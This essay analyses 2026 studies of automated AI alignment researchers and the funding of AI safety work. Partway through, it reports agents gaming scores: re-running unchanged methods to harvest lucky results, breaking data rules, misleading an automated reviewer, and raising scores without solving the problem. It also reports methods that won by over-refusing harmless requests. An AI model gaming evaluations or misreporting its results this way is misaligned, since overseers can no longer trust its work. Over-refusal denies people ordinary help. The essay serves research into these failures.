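Researchers can use AI agents to study whether a more varied set of alignment projects improves the best result, which nobody can test directly by rerunning ten years of alignment research. They can start several teams of identical agents, give some teams more varied starting points than others, and score every method the teams produce. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 did this with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments.

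### Training a strong model with a weak model's labels

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supply the labels. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion.

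The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The teacher is the weak model, and the student is the strong model trained on the teacher's labels. The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75. An error of one percentage point in the student's accuracy would change the PGR here by 0.05.

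Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. They worked a combined 800 hours, more than two people could in a week, and were free to invent methods rather than only tune existing ones. The result therefore shows what a large amount of cheap automated work can do, but not that one agent is better than one researcher.

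### Different starting directions

Wen and colleagues also compared two ways of starting a team of nine agents. In one team, each agent got a different research direction, while the other team got none. The directions were short and vague. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes one that suggested combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what a model already knows without giving it labels.

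The team with directions progressed faster and finished with a higher score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the other team still reached almost three times the human result, which would be a little under 0.69.

To measure how varied the ideas were, the researchers had Claude sort them into eleven families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. They then calculated the Shannon entropy

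H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i. H is zero if every idea belongs to one family and 3 bits if the ideas are spread evenly over eight. Agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families, mainly self-training. Agents with directions stayed more varied.

More detailed guidance made the results worse. In earlier development runs, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to try, but many came from the same few families, and many that sounded good did not work. In the main experiment, agents succeeded with several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

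This is direct evidence that a wider spread of starting points can help, but it comes from one team of each kind. The nine agents in a team shared their findings and code, so a single lucky discovery could have raised all their scores, and they do not count as nine independent tests.

The methods also worked less reliably elsewhere. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives its PGR as 0.78. Anthropic tested only one method at that scale, so nobody knows how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

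### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much larger study of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. For each failure, four agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. They had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small model with each method.

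The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Each was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, using a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. A method therefore scored zero overall if it failed to improve on just one benchmark. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its goal.

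For all ten failures, models trained with the top methods also scored better than the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. In most cases, these models also behaved better in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents scenarios and talks to the model over several turns. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of human ideas by paying 28 safety researchers to write 30 proposals, with up to eight hours for each. They started 30 runs from these proposals and 30 without them, and the two groups reached similar scores.

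A further experiment on jailbreaks varied the spread of ideas within a team. It compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each:

- Teams with no human idea.
- Teams in which all five agents started from the same human idea.
- Teams in which each agent started from a different human idea.

None of the three kinds of team did clearly better than the others, and the teams with no human idea finished highest on average. Teams with five different ideas had a more varied early search than teams with a shared idea. Their entropy was 1.9 bits compared with 1.5, equivalent to using 3.7 families of methods equally instead of 2.8. But this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, close to using a single family.

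In this experiment, different starting points did not keep the agents' ideas varied. No team's ideas stayed varied, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if they had. With seven runs of each kind, it would also probably have missed any difference smaller than about 1.6 times the standard deviation between runs.

Chen and colleagues also report that the diversity of ideas did not correlate with progress. Across the ten main runs, diversity stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while the best score so far rose. This is weak evidence, because the best score so far can never fall, whatever happens to diversity. They found that the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, and suggest that the early, exploratory phase was the productive one. But chance alone could produce the same pattern. If a team tried 160 methods whose scores were random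 draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the best of the first 40 would on average reach 81% of the final best.

### Requiring novel methods

Another experiment encouraged variety throughout the search. An AI judge rated how surprising each proposal was from 1 to 100, and agents could train a model only if the rating was above 60. The table compares the winning methods with and without this rule. Its figures for surprise and the share of the gap closed come from the PDF version of Chen and colleagues' paper.

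| Failure | Surprise rating | Share of gap closed | Result of the rule in audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 without, 64 with | 23% without, 34% with | Worse, and barely better than no training |
| Power seeking | 42 without, 66 with | 41% without, 41% with | Much better |

On sycophancy, the novel method did better on the benchmarks but worse in the audit. It helped most with power seeking, where the benchmarks showed no difference between the two methods but the audit showed very different behavior. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have had no reason to prefer the novel method for power seeking.

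Each failure had only one run with the rule. When Chen and colleagues repeated other sycophancy experiments, the scores varied by more than the differences between conditions, which were as large as 12 points. The 11-point gain on sycophancy could therefore be luck.

An experiment that restricted which methods agents could try gives the clearest sign that different kinds of method matter. On sycophancy, agents limited to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, closed at most 4.5% of the gap when they could create their own data. When Chen and colleagues also allowed self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, the best result rose to 18.7%. With no restrictions, it was 26.4%.

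The agents limited to supervised fine-tuning with their own data proposed more methods than those in any other run but finished last. This fits the selection model, in which extra approaches of the same type add little. However, there was again one run per condition, and the kinds of method these agents couldn't use may have been better on average as well as adding variety.

### Why the studies disagree about spread

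The teams in the April study began with some code for existing methods but no survey of the literature. In August, every team could read a survey of published methods before it started, so a human proposal may have given the agents little new information. The proposals came from researchers who knew the same literature, and the best human idea for reducing deception used the same basic mechanism as the best agent method.

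The tasks differed too. Weak-to-strong supervision is an open problem on which most existing methods had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of only about 0.2, so an agent could gain a lot by trying something else. Several of the August failures, by contrast, already had a well-known fix. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods followed one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Agents lose little by converging on a known family of methods if it is the best one.

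The human ideas in August were also complete proposals that the agents had to implement faithfully before trying anything else, while the April directions were only vague suggestions. Wen and colleagues had found that specific ideas worked much worse than vague directions, although Claude had written the ideas. The August result therefore does not contradict the finding that vague directions help.

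Finally, the April result could be partly luck. It would take several more pairs of teams to find out.

Work on other research agents gives some support to funding a wider spread of approaches. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which proposes a way to make agents' ideas more original, cites a 2025 finding by Audran-Reiss and colleagues that agents with more diverse ideas do better on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 experiments, agents began with different designs but moved towards the same ones as they saw each other's scores on a shared leaderboard. Their choices became varied again when the system set aside part of the budget for diversity.

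Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of the same agent often got stuck at very different scores, and that much more computing time did not close the gap. To address this, they periodically split a run into parallel copies that kept the files but started a new conversation, then continued from the copy with the highest score. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this raised the average normalised score by 44.4% over picking the best of several independent runs that used the same total computing.

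Sharing results may still be worth the loss of variety. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a sycophancy run, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this was again a single run. Cai and colleagues' method gives agents a new start while keeping the benefit of earlier work, but it uses scores to choose which copy to continue, so it works only where the score is reliable.

### Optimising a single benchmark

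The August study also shows that a high score on one benchmark can be a poor guide to performance on others. Chen and colleagues had a team optimise for only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, where the negative figure means it made the model worse.

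The paper concludes that the method was specific to one benchmark, but its own chart shows that the method also closed 69.4% of the gap on a third unseen benchmark, which tests tool-using agents. Good results on one benchmark carried over to some tests but not others, and nobody could have predicted which ones from the original score.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a more consistent result. Each of three eight-agent teams optimised for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed between 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its own benchmark. But when Chen and colleagues ran the three winning methods on the benchmarks their teams had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

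Methods could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing too often. On one of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while methods that passed it closed 28.6%. The same thing happened in a week-long run in which agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce ten kinds of safety failure at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Without the refusal check, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful while producing a less useful model.

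*Beneath the Diff* (2026) connects flawed benchmarks with a loss of variety. In automated research loops, agents can settle on a narrow set of changes because those changes reliably raise the score, even when the system has not really improved. Their methods can therefore become less useful as well as more alike.

Optimising several benchmarks worked better, but a higher benchmark score still did not always mean a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Lower audit scores indicate safer models.

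| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle method was about as safe as the winner in both cases. If that pattern holds, ranking the top half of the methods more precisely on the same benchmarks would add little safety. But Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, which is too few to tell whether safety stops improving near the top of the ranking or just improves more slowly.

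### The best of many noisy scores

Chen and colleagues point out that each winning score is the best of roughly 150, so it is probably too high. In the selection model, with spread σ and measurement error τ, the best of n scores exceeds the winner's true value on average by

e(n) × τ² / √(σ² + τ²)

For 150 methods, e(n) is about 2.65. The table shows the bias when each score has an error of 5 percentage points.

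| Spread of true values | Winner's lead over the average score | Part of the lead due to luck |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 54.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 points | 18.7 | 9.4 |
| 0 points | 13.2 | 13.2 |

The bias is small when methods differ substantially, but it grows as agents converge on variations of one method, and luck is then likely to account for more of each new record.

Hu and Tang (2026) measured this bias in a related setting in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better on a small set of questions. They then checked the results on 600 other questions. The final score on the small set was 13 to 20 points too high when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

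More questions made the scores more accurate, but did not always lead to better instructions. Real improvement grew with the number of questions when the task was classifying questions, but not when it was solving school mathematics problems. This may be partly because there were too few good candidates. In exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were better than the version they would replace.

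The bias in a reported result is easier to remove. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 new questions removed it on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. In the August study, the audits served this purpose because the researchers did not use them to choose the winners.

Agents can also exploit noise deliberately. Chen and colleagues' monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. If each score has an error of 5 points, the best of ten runs would on average be 7.7 points above the method's true value. In the other 13 cases, agents broke rules about training data or misled the automated reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed some cheating.

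In the April study, agents could submit results as often as they liked, and some repeatedly kept whichever random variation had scored best. They also found several ways to raise scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Limiting submissions stopped this only with a very strict limit of about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

### Side effects that the checks could miss

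In the August study, a method had to pass three tests of general ability: knowledge questions, mathematics problems and following instructions. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 questions and a pass rate of 70%, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so a method could drop by just under about 12.7 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues estimate the largest drop that would pass at roughly 11 to 13 points.

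Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but if training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The results were not fully independent, because some of the methods shared the same untrained model, but a real loss of ability is still the likely explanation. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper, says more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserved general ability.

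A better analysis could detect more of these losses using the same data. Testing the difference between the two scores directly, instead of checking whether their intervals overlap, would lower the limit from 12.7 to about 9 points. Comparing the models' answers question by question, as Miller recommended, could lower it further.

### Whether designing evaluations is the new bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic's summary says only that evaluation "could become" the bottleneck and notes that the researchers chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

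The jailbreak experiments in the August study support the claim for problems of that kind. Using the same small model, one experiment varied the supply of ideas and another varied the benchmark. Adding five different human ideas did not improve the agents' scores. When agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their gains did not carry over to others. The method from the main run, which used several benchmarks, also worked on an unseen one. In this setting a funder would probably gain more from another good benchmark than from another human proposal. Ideas were also cheap, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers received $150.

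But the April study is weaker support for its own conclusion, because its most successful team relied on different research directions, so the supply of varied ideas still limited the results. The directions were short and easy to write, but the agents did not come up with the same variety without them.

The claim also applies only where researchers can score results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that handled the engineering for two open-ended research projects but did not produce work at the level of a top conference. Experts found the agents' first hypotheses interesting. However, the agents often failed to recognise which criticisms mattered, and when experiments disproved their hypotheses, they struggled to find new approaches, which better benchmarks would not have supplied.

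Designing an evaluation takes ideas too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that when people and agents create benchmarks together, people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the ideas. Some alignment failures have no benchmark because they are rare or new, as Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the August study. Someone must work out what to look for before an evaluation can be designed for them.

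Even a good benchmark may be slow to use. The agents in August could try about 150 methods per failure because each took only half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each method took a week to train and test, five agents in parallel would need 30 weeks to try 150, and choosing which ideas to try would matter much more.

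## Where alignment money goes and the dispute over ambitious bets

Anthropic's automated researchers are cheap, but most alignment research still depends on people, and their funding has grown fast. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (which includes training and recruiting researchers) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These totals include both new approaches and evaluation, so separating the two requires looking at individual grants.

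### Grants for new approaches

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on the theory of AI debate. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution will pursue several lines of theory and experiment, and use AI heavily to speed them up. Its launch post described these as bets "all of which could fail", but said success in any one would give more confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will be aligned.

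Resolution argues that AI can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check their results than experimenters who try to raise a benchmark score. This is a good answer to part of the evaluation problem, because a computer can check a proof. But a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so somebody still has to judge whether a trained neural network satisfies those assumptions.

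The Alignment Project, the British-led programme that chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, has £27 million in all. That is about $36 million, less than a quarter of Resolution's grant, and comes to at most £450,000 per project on average. Its organisers wanted unusual work. In its research agenda, The Alignment Project said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates. The AI Security Institute gives examples from well outside the usual methods:

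- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. One question is what a system should remember and what it should forget.
- Researchers at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

UK AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but according to a later notice on its page *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely that year.

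OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth. It wanted research that could succeed even if today's dominant methods fail. It also argued that AI companies have the advantage in work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while independent researchers can explore theory that fits no company's plans. OpenAI had no part in choosing the projects. Its money let the programme fund more proposals that reviewers had already approved, roughly the next ones on the list, so the gain in variety depended on how much these differed from the ones already funded.

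Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, looks for founders instead of projects. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a charity that runs an open funding platform, lists three grant sizes: $200,000 to $2 million to start, $2 million to $20 million for the next stage, and $20 million to more than $200 million for growth. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) asks for ambitious AI safety initiatives of any kind, so a new testing organisation could qualify as easily as a new alignment approach.

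The company AE Studio deliberately looks for overlooked ideas. It first put profits from its consulting business into brain-computer interfaces, hoping that enhancing people's abilities would help them solve alignment. When it came to expect advanced AI sooner, it shifted more effort to alignment research. Its nonprofit, the AI Alignment Foundation, says it exists to support bets that typical funders neglect. One is self-other overlap, which means training a model to represent itself and others similarly so that it has less basis for deceiving them.

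Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that this work occupies only about 15 full-time staff, and AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026) offered six people $12,000 each for eight weeks. Some of the work is less neglected than the name implies. The foundation's funders include Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, and one of its projects is gradient routing, which confines what a network learns to chosen parts of it. Arb Research's 2025 field review lists gradient routing under unlearning, an area with 10 to 50 full-time researchers and several large funders.

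### Grants for evaluation

One count of the public grants database of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, found $28 million in technical AI safety grants for 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of that, leaving about $9 million for everything else. By the same count, technical funding other than evaluation had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The database is a poor guide to recent spending because Coefficient Giving adds some grants late and leaves others out, but a missing grant or two would hardly reverse the pattern.

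The largest recent grant for measurement is $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks. This is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI over the previous four years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of over $10 million in 2023. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists tests of AI agents' hacking skills and their ability to carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. According to Manifund, the fund now seems to be winding down. The company Mercor's newer $5 million fund includes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, among its interests.

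Most of this money pays for finding out what AI models can do. A smaller, less visible share pays for testing whether alignment methods work. A grants database might give the same label to the planted-fault test in the funder's pile and a benchmark of hacking skills, though the two have little in common.

Some organisations do both kinds of work. Redwood Research develops AI control, a set of methods for safely getting useful work from models that may be misaligned. It also helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Ben Smith, 2026) reports a $36 million grant to Redwood in November 2025, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. The AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, also tests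 models, studies alignment and gives grants.

| Recipient or programme | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m, of which $52m is conditional | New approaches |
| Redwood Research | Over $70m for two years | Both |
| Epoch AI | $68m for three years | Measuring AI progress |
| Alignment Project | £27m (about $36m) | New approaches |
| Institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety | $10m to start | New approaches |
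| Frontier Model Forum's fund | Over $10m since 2023 | Mostly testing what models can do |

### How concentrated the funding is

Manifund's table of funders, last updated on 1 November 2026, shows about $566 million of giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of it, or 72%. A standard way to express such concentration is to square each funder's share sᵢ, add the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

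Effective number of funders = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

This gives an effective number of funders of about 1.8, so the money was as concentrated as if fewer than two equal funders had supplied it all. The funders' expected totals for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 54%, and the effective number would rise to 3.0.

These figures are rough. Coefficient Giving's 2025 total includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and without that money its share would be 67%. Some grants appear twice because one funder passed money through another. The 2026 figures also mix committed money with funding ambitions. For instance, the OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the expected total but had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November.

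Concentrated funding makes many decisions depend on the same people's judgement, though a single funder can still support many different approaches. Coefficient Giving now approves a typical grant when one other person agrees with the grantmaker who investigated it. This gives individual grantmakers something like the discretion of an ARPA-E programme director, and makes it easier to fund a proposal that would have lost out if a panel had averaged its members' opinions. But a researcher whom this small staff consistently underrates has few other places to seek a large grant.

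The funder table also leaves out AI companies' own spending, which shapes the field more than the listed funders do. Arb Research estimates that over 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means improving models by adjusting them in response to their outputs. That is more than 30 times the number working on AE Studio's neglected approaches. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for iterative alignment because it makes their products more useful. Even with a billion dollars of philanthropy, most alignment staff may therefore still work on variations of RLHF and related training methods.

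None of the available databases can divide the whole field neatly between new approaches and evaluation. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and left out general tests of capability. It also lists Irving's research on debate in an area funded by most of the industry, although Coefficient Giving counts his new organisation among its boldest bets. Manifund's database is larger and, according to *Announcing Trace*, covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants since 2003. However, Manifund's *Trace* (2026) warns that AI assigned most of its subject labels and that some may be wrong.

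### The dispute over ambition

In a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Dan Braun thanked people who had tried ambitious AI safety research that had not worked, or not yet. He wished that the typical safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems, but said that job and funding incentives discouraged this. His examples of worthwhile ambitious work included the theory of deep learning, some interpretability research, and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers).

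Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed about jobs but not about funding. Many of the jobs are at AI companies, which tend to move people to whatever problems matter to the company at the time. He could not think of any ambitious directions that he wanted the AI safety community to encourage more strongly, and he thought LessWrong's readers were too enthusiastic and credulous about new ones. He was glad that some people had tried such directions, and gave the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work as an example.

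Shlegeris pointed out that Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that works like a human brain, has funding. Braun replied that Byrnes could probably earn more than ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. Both can be right, because a grant can be large enough to make a project possible and still far too small to compete with a company's salary. A funder who wants more such researchers may therefore need to raise the pay of those it already supports. Resolution intends to pay well above academic and nonprofit rates, though it will not match the shares that AI companies offer.

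Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, said he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for technical work that used mathematical methods to seek higher assurance of safety. He counted only grants to people who were trying to reduce the risk of misalignment and knew the forum's literature well. He did not claim that this was enough, and said Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more, but he thought the sum was some evidence that funders were not strongly discouraging ambitious work.

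Nadeau's figure is good evidence that ambitious theory could get money, and funding since May has strengthened his case. The grant to Resolution alone is four times as large as his figure. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

But Irving is an established alignment researcher and Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Their grants reveal little about the chances of an unknown researcher with a strange idea. Small funders' recent rounds were highly competitive:

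- An initiative called grantmaking.ai divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications, or about 6%.
- The first round of a fund for research on corrigibility, which means keeping AI systems willing to accept correction, supported eight of more than 100 applicants.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make 100 to 200 early-stage grants a year, made 20 in 2025 and closed in 2026.

The training organisation BlueDot Impact has filled part of the gap, with 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200. Many of these help people start a career or a small project and would not pay for years of work on a new approach.

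The participants also meant different things by ambition. Nadeau counted mathematical work on high assurance. Braun meant research on fundamental problems that could greatly improve people's ability to guide AI, and admitted that he had bundled this with work people do at a financial sacrifice. Under either definition, an ambitious project need not be a divergent bet. The attempt to explain neural networks completely was very ambitious, but it was also popular and well funded. A modest experiment on self-other overlap may rest on more unusual assumptions. A funder worried about approaches failing together should care more about their assumptions than the size of their goals.

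Ambition can also make research worse. One participant argued that researchers aiming at a grand result tend to ignore interesting findings they cannot yet see how to scale up, and preferred to encourage creative work. Another saw value in narrow projects because they give quick feedback, especially to people new to research. These are reasonable objections to telling every researcher to be more ambitious, but weaker ones to paying a few experienced teams to try ambitious projects.

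### When researchers converge on one problem

An older argument against spreading people across different approaches merely to diversify is that if researchers start from different ideas and all come to see the same problem as the most important, their agreement is evidence that they are right. As an example, the alignment theorist John Wentworth said in an interview that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from very different directions and were all working on roughly the same question of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from.

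The strength of this argument depends on whether the researchers reached their views independently. Suppose there are five candidate problems and one is the most important. Each researcher has a 40% chance of picking it and a 15% chance of picking each of the others. If three researchers independently pick the same problem, the probability that it is the right one is

0.4³ / (0.4³ + 4 × 0.15³) = 83%

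If two of them followed the third, the probability is still only 40%. Alignment researchers read the same forums, apply to the same funders and often want jobs at the same few companies, so their agreement usually supports a probability between the two figures.

When researchers independently converge on a problem they think central, that is a good reason not to order them off it, but a much weaker reason for all of them to use the same method. Wentworth's example concerned a shared problem, which three theorists can attack with different assumptions. Funding several methods for one important problem avoids most of the objection, because nobody has to work on something they consider pointless. The modular system could count as one of these methods if its parts were meant to solve the supervision problem that debate addresses.

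Some of the agreement among today's researchers also comes from their employers. When companies pay several hundred people to improve chatbots by similar methods, the number of people using those methods is poor evidence that the methods are the best.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is an ambitious bet that attracted a large following and then lost it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that researchers might understand the inner workings of AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards a full account of neural networks by breaking a network's activity into understandable components and then trying to describe how they combined to produce behaviour.

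In December 2026 the team announced new priorities. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch bad behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, and to find out why models misbehaved in real incidents. It also continues some basic research on how models think. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Lewis Smith and colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly, with experiments to measure progress.

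In the exchange with Braun, Shlegeris said that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks in terms of their internal mechanisms, had probably been quite bad for AI safety as a whole during its ambitious period, because talented people could have done something more useful. He also thought the field's ambition had made its research worse. He wished researchers had adopted the practical attitude earlier, or had been much more careful in their claims about progress towards the larger goal.

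The two teams' decisions support part of this criticism, because both teams knew the work better than almost anyone and chose to do less of it. Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. But several of his reasons for the change concern new needs rather than failures of the earlier work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. A team could reasonably put a promising long-term project aside to work on that problem.

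The opportunity cost is also hard to establish because it depends on what the researchers would have done otherwise, and some might have joined teams that make AI more capable. Some of the ambitious work may also have helped with the practical tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The company says it learned a great deal from earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders, although their output was complicated and needed expert interpretation. Text is easier to use, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

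Measurement probably matters more here than whether the original bet was wise. Google DeepMind got its negative results for sparse autoencoders by trying them on practical tasks. If researchers had run more such trials earlier, they could have reduced the effort sooner and still kept a few people on the long-term goal. An ambitious project becomes much more expensive when hundreds of people join it before anyone has a good way to test whether it is working.

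Now that two leading teams have moved away from seeking a complete understanding of neural networks, a grant to continue that work would add more variety than it would have a few years ago, when the largest companies were among the many pursuing it. Their departure also makes success look less likely, so a funder should ask for a specific reason why a new team would overcome the obstacles that stopped them.

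### Whether money is the limit

Donations may soon grow far beyond current budgets. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic went public in November at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the wealth of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy.

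Much of this would go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. But if 5% went to AI safety, that would equal the total that the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026.

The money is far from certain. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that the size of the gifts depends on the share price and that the founders can withdraw their pledge. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on Claude's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that even funders who never worked at these companies have much of their wealth tied to AI.

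Such a crash would threaten both new approaches and evaluation, but evaluation also faces conflicts of interest. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Donors who own shares in a company may be reluctant to pay for a test that could embarrass it. Some funders have tried to avoid such conflicts. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient Giving normally donates any shares it receives from investments in AI companies to a malaria charity.

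For now, the people who spend the money say they are short of staff and projects they can trust. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Its chief executive told Smith that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff. Nearly a third of Resolution's grant depends partly on whether it can hire.

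By Manifund's estimates, about 140 full-time staff at all the listed funders will handle the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, or about $13 million per person. This favours large grants to known organisations, because investigating a $50,000 proposal can take almost as long as investigating a much larger one. Spending on higher salaries, more grantmakers and more computing can relieve some of the shortage, but only slowly. Coefficient Giving values a grant made today above the same grant in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan.

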